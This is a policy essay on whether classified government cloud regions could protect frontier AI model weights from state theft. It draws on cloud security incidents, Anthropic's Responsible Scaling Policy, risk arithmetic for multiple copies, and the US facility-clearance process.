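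In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the defence department's cloud systems, which held sensitive information below the classified level. The department required the people who handled such data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers and entered their fixes into the government's systems. ProPublica found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to judge the work. Escorts without that skill could mistake a back door for a repair, so they offered little protection against espionage.

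The arrangement satisfied the contracting rules, and Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice it. Microsoft repeatedly said that it had disclosed the practice to the government. But ProPublica obtained a security plan that the company had submitted to the defence department, and the plan mentioned neither the operations in China nor any foreign engineers.

Microsoft announced within days that it would stop using China-based engineers for the department's cloud services, according to Nextgov's *Microsoft ends use of China-based engineers to patch DOD systems* (2025). The department then sent the company a "letter of concern" about a "breach of trust", a milder step than the notice that can lead to losing a contract. It also ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation, partly into whether the engineers had, in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's words, "put anything in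 the code that we didn't know about". Microsoft promised to work with the government on its security protocols but declined to comment on the omissions from its plan.

ProPublica reported that in September 2025 the department banned cloud vendors from using China-based staff on its systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by their other foreign engineers. Hegseth had earlier written that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" have access, but his department later told ProPublica that escorted foreign staff might be an acceptable risk, depending partly on their country of origin. Microsoft confirmed that it had used a similar escort arrangement in its Government Community Cloud, a service for civilian agencies.

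ProPublica exposed an opportunity for spying, but its reports don't describe a known theft. The same arrangement would be much harder to run in a classified region, where engineers abroad can't connect and the operators must hold clearances themselves. It is more worrying for a developer that officials judged the cloud largely from what the provider told them, and didn't learn who was doing the maintenance until journalists found out. Accreditation of a classified region also depends on documents that the provider prepares, although inspectors visit the buildings. A developer that wants to know who works on its servers should therefore ask for maintenance records as well as the certificate.

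The second case was a customer's mistake. *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026) first reported that a contractor for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks, had published credentials for several highly privileged accounts in Amazon's GovCloud. The credentials stayed in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code, for almost six months. The folder was called "Private CISA", and one file in it, "importantAWStokens", contained administrator credentials for three GovCloud servers, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

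CISA, the agency responsible for the government's cybersecurity, learned of the leak from outsiders, including the journalist Brian Krebs. *CISA Contractor Left AWS Admin Credentials Exposed on Public GitHub* (Asokan, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it took "swift and comprehensive action" once it knew. The leak occurred because the contractor exposed the credentials, not because Amazon's defences failed.

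A developer's employees could make the same mistake with credentials for a classified region, but the consequences would be smaller. A stranger who found the credentials online could not reach the login page without access to a connected classified network or help from an insider. The air gap therefore gives the developer more protection than it would have in an ordinary government cloud, against its own carelessness as well as the provider's.

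### The providers' commercial clouds

The best-documented failure by a provider is Microsoft's loss of a signing key. When a user logs in to a cloud service, the service issues a token, a signed record that identifies the user to other systems. Anyone with the signing key can forge tokens and enter other people's accounts without their passwords.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a group affiliated with the Chinese government used such a key to read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

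Several controls failed together. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them after a replacement caused a major outage that year. It had no alarm for the age of active keys. A separate flaw in the email service let a consumer key open company and agency accounts. The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, using an alert its staff had written for a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence.

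Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations but could not tell the board how the group had obtained the key. In a September 2023 post, it had said the key probably got out in a crash dump, a saved copy of a machine's memory. According to the post, a signing system on an isolated network had crashed, and the dump was later moved to a debugging system on the internet-connected corporate network. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the post. Its leading theory remained that operational errors had let the key out of the secure environment.

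The crash-dump theory is unproven, but it is a useful warning. Microsoft admitted that its old debugging process did not forbid staff from moving dumps out of the isolated environment. A dump from a server that runs a model could contain model weights. A developer using a classified region would need to know whether the provider saves dumps and whether it ever exports them to engineers outside the region who know the software better.

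Microsoft revoked the stolen key, fixed the flaw in its email service, replaced its other signing keys and improved its monitoring. The board still called the company's security culture "inadequate". It also noted a second intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which hackers whom the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service reached executives' email, internal systems and some source code. The source code matters more to classified regions than the email does, because those regions closely match the commercial product. A spy who finds a flaw in the commercial code may have found one in the classified version too, though he would still need access to the classified region to exploit it.

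These failures shouldn't count equally against every provider, because the board found that other cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack on Microsoft. A developer using a classified region would therefore be relying on the provider's security practices as well as the region's accreditation. It could ask whether the region's signing keys are separate from the commercial ones, how often the provider replaces them, and which logs the customer may see.

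### Whether to trust the provider's own people

In all of these cases the provider was at worst careless. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, raised the possibility of a provider stealing the weights itself in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that the company had promised more security than it could deliver. Before its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. But Anthropic runs Claude on servers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka wrote that a provider's staff, with a senior executive's backing, could walk up to a server and copy the weights out of it.

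One commenter thought this underrated the defences, arguing that the weights run in a locked-down environment that receives keys only as needed, inside buildings designed to guard against insiders. The commenter added that the same companies host Top Secret computing with the added SCI restrictions, so they presumably have some of the best insider controls anywhere. Habryka replied that nobody he had talked to in computer security considered data in the memory of an ordinary cloud data centre safe from the executives who run it. He said a top-secret cloud might be different, but he understood that Claude ran in ordinary Amazon data centres.

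The commenter wrongly generalised from the company to all of its buildings. Microsoft was operating Top Secret regions during years when it also relied on engineers in China for the defence department's unclassified cloud. Insider controls apply to a particular site and its staff. For the same reason, weaknesses in ordinary data centres don't prove that a Top Secret site has them. The commenter had a stronger point in complaining that Habryka hadn't identified which safeguards would fail. Habryka offered a two-to-one bet on an independent expert's opinion, which is a sign of confidence but doesn't identify those safeguards.

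Anthropic's answers depended mainly on the meaning of "insider". Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere, and that he couldn't discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, pointed out that the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning people with persistent access to systems that process weights. He read this category as including people at the cloud companies. Habryka thought that reading was a stretch, and estimated that the policy would then exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers would have assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access. Habryka thought the relevant number was how many people could physically reach the machines.

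They also disagreed about motive. Habryka guessed there was a 6 percent chance that one of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year. Karnofsky thought executives were unlikely to support it, at least until AI became far more capable. The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, said that it would be a felony and that getting caught would harm Microsoft far more than the theft could benefit it. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence that a cloud provider had ever stolen a customer's weights.

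A classified region makes it harder for an executive to order the theft of model weights, because the executive would need a clearance and a reason to enter, and cleared employees who helped would risk prison as well as their jobs. But SL4 and SL5 concern foreign intelligence services, which don't need an executive's help if they have one technician with access to the hosts. The region's main advantage over a private site is the government's vetting, and the same kind of vetting cleared Snowden.

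## Copies of the same weights outside the classified region

A classified region protects weights only if the developer has no less protected copy elsewhere, since a spy service will go for whichever copy is easiest to reach. This condition is hard to meet because routine work produces many copies of a frontier model. A training run saves checkpoints. Engineers make compressed versions that store each weight in fewer bits, and researchers train variants for experiments. Every group of servers that answers customers has to load the weights, including the servers of any cloud partner that resells the model. Some of these files differ slightly from the finished model, but a checkpoint from the day before training ended would still be worth stealing.

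### Government copies, holding places and research sites

Whether a classified region makes weights safer depends on what the developer uses it for. The most common use so far is hosting a copy for government agencies that want a model to work on secret documents and can't send those documents to a public service. The region protects the agency's information and guards the copy of the weights inside it well, but the commercial copies stay outside, and the developer now has one more copy that could be stolen.

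A developer could also use a region to store a model that it has decided not to release. *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 issue of the newsletter Exponential View, describes how Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. A developer might well want to lock up a model with that skill. The region can improve security a great deal in this case, because no customer needs the model and the developer can delete every other copy. But security improves only once the last outside copy is gone. If the developer trained the model on an ordinary cluster, a spy already inside that cluster may have taken a checkpoint weeks earlier.

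The most ambitious use of a classified region is to make it the main site for training and research. The region would then protect the weights from the first checkpoint onwards. It would also help protect research methods, which are small enough to be taken out despite a limit on outgoing data. But a developer that sells the finished model over the internet has to send a copy out of the region, so the region's protection of that model ends on the day of release. The region would still protect unreleased models, which usually include the developer's most capable one.

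### Frontier models already on classified systems

Developers have been putting models on classified systems since at least 2024.

| Model | Classified system | Date | How the weights got in | Also served to the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A GPT-4-based model | Microsoft's air-gapped cloud for intelligence agencies | Reported May 2024 | No public account | Yes, GPT-4 |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon's Top Secret cloud | Announced by early 2025 | No public account | Yes |
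| OpenAI's o3 | Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos | Delivered May 2025; on a classified network by August | Locked briefcases under armed guard | Yes |
| Models from eight companies | Defence department IL6 and IL7 networks | Agreements announced 1 May 2026 | No public account | The department named no models |

Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 was the first time a major language model had run fully separated from the internet, a Microsoft executive told Fortune (2024). The agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified information they collect, but worried that their data could leak or be hacked. Microsoft isolated the model to address that worry. This didn't require protecting GPT-4 from theft, and ChatGPT's customers kept using GPT-4 from ordinary data centres.

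Amazon's case is similar. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* announced that Bedrock, a service that offers several companies' models, had received authority to operate in the Top Secret cloud. AWS promised government customers that it would not retain their queries, use them to improve the models, or share them with the models' developers. These promises all protect the customer's data. Anthropic also sold the same model commercially, and AWS presented this as an advantage because agencies would get the latest Claude instead of a special edition.

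Only the transfer to Los Alamos National Laboratory has been publicly described in detail. The laboratory, in New Mexico, works on nuclear weapons, and its Venado supercomputer is government-owned and not part of any cloud. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, where researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share the machine.

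*The classified frontier* attributes the briefcases to the air gap, since a machine with no internet connection can't download a model. The dates don't quite fit, because Vox reports that the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August, about three months after the delivery, and had used it for a wide range of scientific research until then. The laboratory's computers were already closed to the wider internet, though, so carrying the weights in was probably still the practical choice. The guards may have been there to prevent tampering as much as theft. They were guarding one copy of a model that OpenAI was also serving to the public from connected data centres.

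The May 2026 agreements will probably add more copies than any of these earlier deployments. The War Department said the companies would provide resources to deploy their systems on both IL6 and IL7, and a model on two separate classified networks would normally need a copy on each. The department also wants to avoid depending on any single supplier, so it will host models from several rivals. Some of the infrastructure for this already exists. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle alone runs ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, which support work up to Top Secret.

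The same companies also supply AI for the department's unclassified work. GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, started with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. More than 1.3 million people have used it. The May agreements do not include Anthropic after a contract dispute, which DefenseScoop (2026) links to ethical limits on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance.

GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 were also public products. Claude Gov is an exception, because Anthropic offered this set of models only to US national security customers. When Anthropic announced them in June 2025, some were already running in classified environments. Such a model needs no copies on public servers, though its developer may still hold the weights on the ordinary systems where it trained them. There is no public account of a developer moving a model into a classified region and then deleting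 the copies outside. The deployments are still evidence that a frontier model can run behind an air gap and that people can work with it there. Users at Los Alamos reach o3 from their desktop computers much as anyone else uses a chatbot, and the laboratory's director for high-performance computing told Vox he was surprised by how quickly they came to depend on it. A developer that kept a dangerous model only in a classified region could therefore still let a limited group of cleared people use it.

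### What an extra copy does to the risk

Keeping a copy in a classified government region does little to protect the same weights stored elsewhere. Suppose a developer also keeps them at ten internet-connected sites, each with an independent 2 percent chance of theft in a given year. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody has published reliable ones. The chance that all ten sites get through the year without a theft is 0.98^10, or about 81.7 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is about 18.3 percent.

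Suppose the developer also puts a copy in a classified region, where the yearly chance of theft is only 0.5 percent. The chance of no theft during the year falls to 0.817 times 0.995, so the chance of at least one theft rises to about 18.7 percent. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

| Illustrative arrangement | Yearly chance that someone steals at least one copy |
|---|---|
| Ten connected sites | 18.3% |
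| Ten connected sites plus the classified region | 18.7% |
| Nine connected sites plus the classified region | 17.0% |
| Ten connected sites, each improved to a 1% risk | 9.6% |
| One connected site plus the classified region | 2.5% |
| The classified region alone | 0.5% |

The region in this example carries a quarter of the risk of a connected site, but adding it still slightly raises the total risk. Replacing one connected site with the region lowers the total by about one percentage point, while halving the risk at all ten connected sites lowers it by nearly nine. A developer that intends to keep selling a model would therefore do better to focus on the sites that serve customers. Even if nobody could ever break into the region, the total risk would be 18.3 percent as long as the other ten sites stayed open.

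Real thefts would not be independent. The ten sites probably run much of the same software, and one administrator's stolen credentials might open several of them. If each site's own risk stays at 2 percent, these links lower the chance of at least one theft in a given year, because thefts cluster in the same years. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a shared flaw exposes all ten sites at once, and that separate causes make up the rest of each site's 2 percent. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 18.3 to about 10.6 percent. In the extreme case, where an attacker who can enter one site can enter them all, it falls to 2 percent.

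An extra copy never reduces the chance of theft, however correlated the risks to the copies are, so the chance can't fall below that of a connected copy while one remains. In the example, theft is at least four times as likely under any arrangement that includes a connected copy as it is with only the classified copy. This comparison assumes the region is as safe as in the example, but it could be less safe because it shares much of its software with the provider's commercial cloud, and the same flaw could expose both.

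The arithmetic also uses a fixed rate of theft, but spies choose their targets. If a developer closed its ten connected sites, a state that wanted the weights would try to steal them from the region, and the risk there would probably rise above 0.5 percent. That risk would have to rise more than thirtyfold to exceed the risk of keeping ten connected copies, but a rise to 2 percent would make the region no safer than a single well-run private site.

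### Anthropic's policy on state attackers

A commercial developer would lose a lot by deleting its connected copies, and Anthropic has explained more openly than most why it won't promise anything similar. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to its models' capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

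Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Only the industry recommendations call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". They apply that standard to models that could significantly help with new chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research. For its own part, Anthropic promised protections against the weapons risk at least as strong as its existing ones. To guard against the theft of a model that could automate research, it promised "moonshot" projects in security research.

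Anthropic said that it could not follow the industry recommendations alone, but it separately committed to staying in line with them if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, and quoted RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" as an example. The quotation is accurate, but SL5 is above the level Anthropic recommends, and RAND did not make that judgement about SL4.

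SL4 may also be too low for a model that can automate research. RAND designed the level to stop a state's standard operations, but a government would probably give top priority to stealing a model that could do the work of an AI company's research staff. Anthropic's recommendation partly allows for this, since it is calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to an industry-wide safety regime.

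GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. The company has since started two of the moonshot projects, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. By July, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic had redefined both capability thresholds, but SL4 was still a recommendation to the industry.

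Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to withstand state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He gave the example of deploying models "only in very limited settings".

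He thought that slowing down in this way would be a mistake for Anthropic, because its rivals would probably carry on and the evidence of danger was likely to stay too ambiguous for a unilateral pause to persuade anyone else. He also had doubts about making the protection of weights the first priority. He wrote that Anthropic's effort to limit how fast data could leave its systems was a reasonable bet, but he worried that the focus on such measures had taken attention from the many small improvements that protect a company against all sorts of attacks.

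Karnofsky's exception for very limited settings is close to the case for a classified region. A model with few users can be kept in a few places, which a developer can guard heavily. His argument is therefore mainly about how much a commercial company would lose by working that way, and it leaves open whether a well-isolated site could withstand an attack by a state. It also applies most strongly to products, since a developer loses much less by isolating a model it never meant to sell.

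### Whether research could move without the public service

One reader of Karnofsky's essay asked how protection against state hackers could be out of reach when the US government was already using Claude to process classified information. The reader reasoned that a server safe enough for that information is also safe enough for the weights.

Others replied that states steal classified information fairly regularly, so the usual controls on Secret and even Top Secret material might not be enough. The warning is fair, although documents are easier to steal than weights. The more damaging reply was that Anthropic also stores the weights in many data centres that have to be connected to the internet. For a model on public sale, the classified deployment is therefore almost no evidence of how safe the weights are. One participant thought the only remedy was to shut down the consumer product and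 lose 99 percent of the company's income, though that percentage looks like a guess.

The reader who raised the question accepted this for models served to the public, but suggested that advanced AI research could still move to protected servers. The reply was that the infrastructure doesn't exist and that building it would halt the company's frontier training for months, if not years, though neither side gave figures.

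Los Alamos provides a little evidence on both sides. The laboratory opened Venado in April 2024 and always planned to move it to a secure network. In May 2025, *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) described the move as under way, and by late August the machine was running o3 on a classified network. Converting this large AI machine took only months, but the laboratory already had cleared staff and long experience running classified computers, and an AI company has much less of either. Vox reports that the move also cut off a number of scientific projects, and that this was a big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science.

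A developer could avoid most of the halt in the same way, by keeping its existing cluster running while it prepares the protected site and then starting a new training run there. This would require enough GPUs in the region and paying for two sets of hardware for a while. The halt is unavoidable only if the developer has to move at once. That could happen, because the weights stay exposed until the switch, and a company that expects dangerous capabilities within two years may not have time to prepare the site first.

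A developer that moved its research into the region would still need to bring some weights out to have anything to sell. It could keep its strongest model inside and sell a smaller one trained on that model's answers, a technique known as distillation, so that the copies outside would be of a weaker model. Distillation clearly transfers a good deal of ability, since rivals already use it without permission. *The classified frontier* reports that Anthropic caught three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generating more than 16 million conversations with Claude to use as training data. The newsletter concludes that containment is no longer feasible, which goes too far. A rival that distills a model gets only an approximation and has to work through accounts that the developer can close, whereas a thief with the weights gets the model itself. But rivals can copy some of the ability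 of any model sold to the public, however well the developer guards its weights.

The region's outbound limit would also constrain distillation. If each of those 16 million conversations ran to 1,000 tokens, the text would total about 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth the size of a one-terabyte model. Sending it through the 400-kilobyte-an-hour interface in RAND's SL3 example would take about 18 years. The developer would instead have to carry the text out on physical media, after checking that nobody had hidden pieces of the weights in it.

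## Who is allowed to run a model in a classified region

An AI developer would need the government's permission to keep its model in a classified region, even if it had deleted every copy outside it. AWS offers its Secret cloud to the intelligence community, the defence department, civilian agencies, defence contractors and the organisations that support them. Its Top Secret cloud serves a similar group, which includes private companies as the government's "mission partners". Companies use these regions to work on the government's behalf, whereas an AI developer would use one to protect its own property.

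### Company property and classified information

Companies that handle government secrets must follow the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Under the manual, information is classified only if someone has determined, under a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act, that it needs protection from disclosure, and has designated it accordingly. A developer therefore can't make its weights classified by deciding that they are dangerous.

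Weights could also become classified through training data. Contractors must apply the classification of their source material to what they make from it, so a model trained on secret documents would probably be secret too. Its weights would then clearly be allowed in the region, but the developer could no longer sell the model to the public.

Ordinary commercial weights also don't fit the government's category for sensitive unclassified information. The manual excludes anything a company keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or the company created it for the government. DISA allows some of this information at IL6, but that permission therefore may not cover a commercial model.

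A company without a clearance almost certainly can't use a classified region for purely commercial work, because it can get a clearance only if it needs access to classified information for a legitimate government requirement. It is unclear whether a company that already has a clearance and a classified contract may store an unrelated commercial model on the same system. The clearance rules neither allow nor forbid this, so the officials who authorize the system would have to decide, and they would have little reason to accept a risk that brought their agency no benefit.

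The rules require a company to need access to classified information, and a developer that is only protecting its own weights doesn't. An agency could argue that keeping powerful weights away from foreign spies is itself a government need, but that wouldn't meet the requirement. The agency would have to give the developer some classified work, and the weights could then be brought in as a tool for that work. The models already running on classified systems were brought in for the same kind of reason.

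An existing Department of Homeland Security programme is slightly closer to what a developer wants. It can share classified information with companies that protect critical infrastructure, and the manual treats their clearances separately. A developer in the programme might receive secret warnings about attacks on its systems, but it wouldn't get a place to store its weights.

### From sponsor to authorization

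A company can't apply for its own clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. This can happen as early as the bidding stage if bidders need access to classified information. The sponsor sends its request to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees cleared companies for the defence department. DCSA's first review includes a check for a "legitimate need to access classified", according to its 2024 briefing for small businesses.

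Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a July 2026 guide for employers that draws on DCSA's briefings and budget documents, lists a weak case for access among the five most common reasons for rejecting a sponsorship. DCSA also drops cases in which the contract requires only background checks or entry to a base. So a developer can't gain access to a classified region just because it wants the government to vet its staff, even though that vetting is one of the best reasons to use one.

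The second step is the facility clearance, which, despite its name, mainly concerns the company and the people who control it. The company must exist under US law, operate in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat programme all need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens. DCSA may also look at investors. Jones notes that a silent investor with a veto on the board counts as a key manager. DCSA will either require that investor to get a clearance or let the company formally exclude them from classified matters.

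Foreign ownership gets its own review. The company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, contracts, debts and income. If DCSA finds that a foreign interest could influence the company in a way that endangers secrets, the company can't have access until it has fixed the problem. The remedy depends on how much power the foreign investor has:

- If it has too few votes to put anyone on the board, a board resolution that keeps it away from classified information may be enough.
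- If it is entitled to a board seat but doesn't control the company, the company may need a security agreement and an outside director who is a cleared US citizen.
- If it controls the company, it may have to accept a minority on the board, or hand its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved.

Income from abroad can be a problem even when a company has no foreign owners, and DCSA may ask the company to reduce it. This could be awkward for an AI developer with customers worldwide. A developer that often raises money would also have to update the form whenever its ownership changed significantly.

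The employees who will use the system also need clearances and a secure place to work, because a customer can't reach a classified region from an ordinary office. Amazon describes private network lines that run to the region from a contractor's "existing secure facilities". Approval to keep classified material on the company's premises is separate from the facility clearance, according to the eCFR. A developer that rents space in a region therefore doesn't have to build a secure data centre, but it still needs a secure room with terminals.

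The last step is a separate review of whatever the company installs. For contractors' classified systems, a DCSA (2020) manual assigns separate roles to an authorizing official, a security control assessor and a "common control provider". A cloud company would probably be the common control provider, responsible for the building, the guards and the servers.

### How long admission takes

DCSA does not publish an average time for a facility clearance. Jones quotes DCSA as saying it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables", and warns that the figures in circulation come from vendors' blogs. DCSA does set two deadlines for the company, both counted from the email in which it accepts the sponsorship. The company must submit its documents by day 20, and fingerprints and requests to investigate its key managers by day 45. DCSA's decision comes later.

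According to Jones, DCSA receives 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and reported in December 2025 that it returned 67 percent of them as incomplete. Common faults are ownership charts that omit the ultimate owner and vague answers about foreign contracts. Under DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023), a company whose package is returned gets a list of corrections and a new due date. An AI developer with dozens of investors and an unusual corporate structure has more to explain than a small engineering firm, so its package is more likely to be returned. The queue is getting shorter, with 247 cases pending in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. DCSA issued 1,132 clearances that year.

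The available figures on the later work of getting a product approved inside a region come from Amazon. AWS says the rules for classified systems often delay new commercial technology by 18 to 24 months. It runs a programme that connects companies with consultants and auditors who know those rules, and has extended it to the Secret and Top Secret regions with six partners. Amy Belcher, an AWS sales director, said partners had cut compliance preparation for commercial AI companies "from over a year to just a few months".

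AWS doesn't name those AI companies or say how many there were, and it has a commercial interest in making the old process look slow and the new one quick. Belcher's figure covers only preparation, so it presumably leaves out the search for a sponsor, the clearance and the government's own review. Some of the partners save time by letting a newcomer build on a platform that already has approvals. This helps a company that sells software to an agency, but it would be less help to a developer that wanted its own isolated system, because most of that system would be new to the assessors.

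### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

Until recently, a contractor with classified work of its own generally had to buy and run the computers for it. On 30 June 2026, AWS opened a service that lets industry do this work in its Secret-East region. The service is for members of the National Industrial Security Program, which the NISPOM governs. Amazon lists defence contractors, federally funded research centres and university-affiliated research centres under DCSA's oversight as eligible. Each customer gets its own tenancy in the region. Dave Levy of AWS, quoted by MeriTalk, said that the War Department uses the same Secret regions.

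DISA gave the service a provisional authorization at IL6, which covers Amazon's side. DCSA supervises the contractors and has extended its framework for classified computers on their premises to what they run in the cloud. Amazon says it guides each customer through DCSA's approval and the network connection. According to Washington Technology, Levy described the service as the result of a "yearslong effort" with the two agencies.

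The main gain for an AI developer is that it can now rent the cloud space itself instead of relying on an agency to do so. But Amazon describes the service as one for "contractor-owned classified workloads", which on a plain reading excludes ordinary commercial weights, though its announcement doesn't discuss them. The developers best placed to use the service already have classified contracts, and may include some of the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements.

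Northrop Grumman, a large weapons and aerospace company, was the first customer. Amazon says that Northrop's first workload would otherwise have required months of buying hardware, and Northrop's Drew Barnes said that the service "fundamentally changes" how the company develops sensitive programmes. Neither gave a figure for how long the move took or what it cost. Northrop already had its clearances and secure buildings, so its experience is a poor guide to how long a newcomer would wait.

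The newsletter article *AWS Built a Classified Cloud for Select Contractors* (Planche, 2026) points out that neither DISA nor DCSA had published an accreditation document, and that the press reports relied on statements by Amazon and its one named customer. The missing document isn't very suspicious, because agencies may prefer not to publish the details of a Secret system, and Amazon would be taking a large and pointless risk by inventing an authorization from its own customer. The claims about speed are more doubtful than the claim of authorization.

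Planche also asks how the service separates one contractor's secrets from a competitor's, which the public accounts don't explain. The question is more pressing for model weights, because rival AI developers could end up in the same region. Before putting weights there, a developer should find out whether anything stronger than software separates contractors.

### The nuclear agency's separate cloud

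On the day AWS launched its service for industry, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants, announced its own cloud environment with AWS for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, and it has tighter limits on access than ordinary Secret information. For example, a temporary Secret clearance is enough for most Secret material but not for Restricted Data.

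According to NNSA (2026), this was the first cloud environment with an "enterprise authorization" to process such data. AWS began running a Secret region in 2017, almost nine years earlier, so authorization for Secret data was evidently not enough for data with special rules. NNSA doesn't explain the delay, which may have had as much to do with the agency's own plans as with security. The new environment connects the agency's scattered sites while keeping boundaries between them, and it will host the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science.

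The government might one day create a special category for the weights of dangerous models. NNSA's cloud is an encouraging precedent because it shows that an agency and a commercial provider can set up a dedicated environment for one kind of information. But it suggests that developers couldn't simply move into the existing Secret regions under the new rules. NNSA had authority over its data, knew which sites needed it and could ask for an environment to suit them, whereas no agency has that role for commercial model weights.

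### A developer with foreign researchers

Suppose an American developer has no classified contract and employs 500 researchers, 200 of whom are not US citizens. It has trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It doesn't plan to release the model and wants to keep it in a Secret region so that no foreign intelligence service can copy it.

| Step | Who decides | What could stop it |
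|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | A government office or cleared contractor, then DCSA | The developer wants a safe place, not access to secrets |
| Facility clearance | DCSA | A key manager can't get a clearance |
| Foreign ownership | DCSA | An investor refuses the conditions |
| Staff and workplace | DCSA, and the contracting agency for each non-citizen | Most of the foreign researchers don't qualify |
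| System authorization | DCSA's authorizing official, or the defence office that owns the system | The official won't accept the remaining risk |

A developer probably can't get into a classified region if it says its purpose is to protect its model weights. It needs a government office that wants to use the model for classified work. For example, if a defence office wanted the model to look for flaws in weapons software, it could sign a contract with the developer and sponsor it, which would give the weights an official reason to be in the region.

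A chief executive who is a foreign citizen would be a serious obstacle at the second step, because non-citizens don't qualify for security clearances. The developer could put the classified work in a subsidiary headed by a cleared American. DCSA reviews a parent and its subsidiary separately, but if it decides that the parent needs a clearance too, the parent must qualify at the same level as the subsidiary, and its chief executive is again an obstacle.

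Foreign ownership is easier to handle if the investors are passive. If a foreign fund has a small stake and no right to a board seat, the developer would probably need only the board resolution, which it must certify every year. If the fund has a board seat, the developer would need the security agreement and the outside director, and might have to persuade the fund to accept terms it did not expect when it invested.

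The 200 foreign researchers are the largest problem. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes the one exception for them, a Limited Access Authorization. It allows access only up to Secret and lasts only for a single project. The manual allows it only in rare cases when a foreign citizen has unusual skills that a government contract urgently needs, and no American who has or could get a clearance is readily available. Before applying, the developer needs either a written decision that the information may be released to that person or an export licence. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and the government must approve a plan for controlling what the person can see, after which the person undergoes a background investigation.

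Two or three indispensable engineers might get through this process. It wasn't designed for 200 people, and with 300 American colleagues it would be hard to argue that no citizen was available. The exception also doesn't cover intelligence information, so even those few engineers might be unable to work on a system that held any.

An official would probably refuse to let 200 uncleared foreign citizens log in to a Secret network, even to work only on their own company's weights, because the official would be blamed for any leak. The developer could argue that its researchers wouldn't have access to classified information, since the manual defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to learn such information, and a partition that held only weights might offer neither. DCSA also has a procedure for people who need to enter a secure area without seeing classified material, in which the request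 goes to the contracting agency. But entering a room under supervision is a smaller matter than logging in to a Secret network.

The developer will probably move the model into the classified region with a small team of cleared Americans, while its other researchers stay outside. If those researchers need the model's weights, the developer will have to keep a copy where they can reach it, and storing another copy in the classified region will no longer protect the weights much. If they can work on an older or smaller model, the plan still works. The developer should find out whether they need the weights before it looks for a sponsor.

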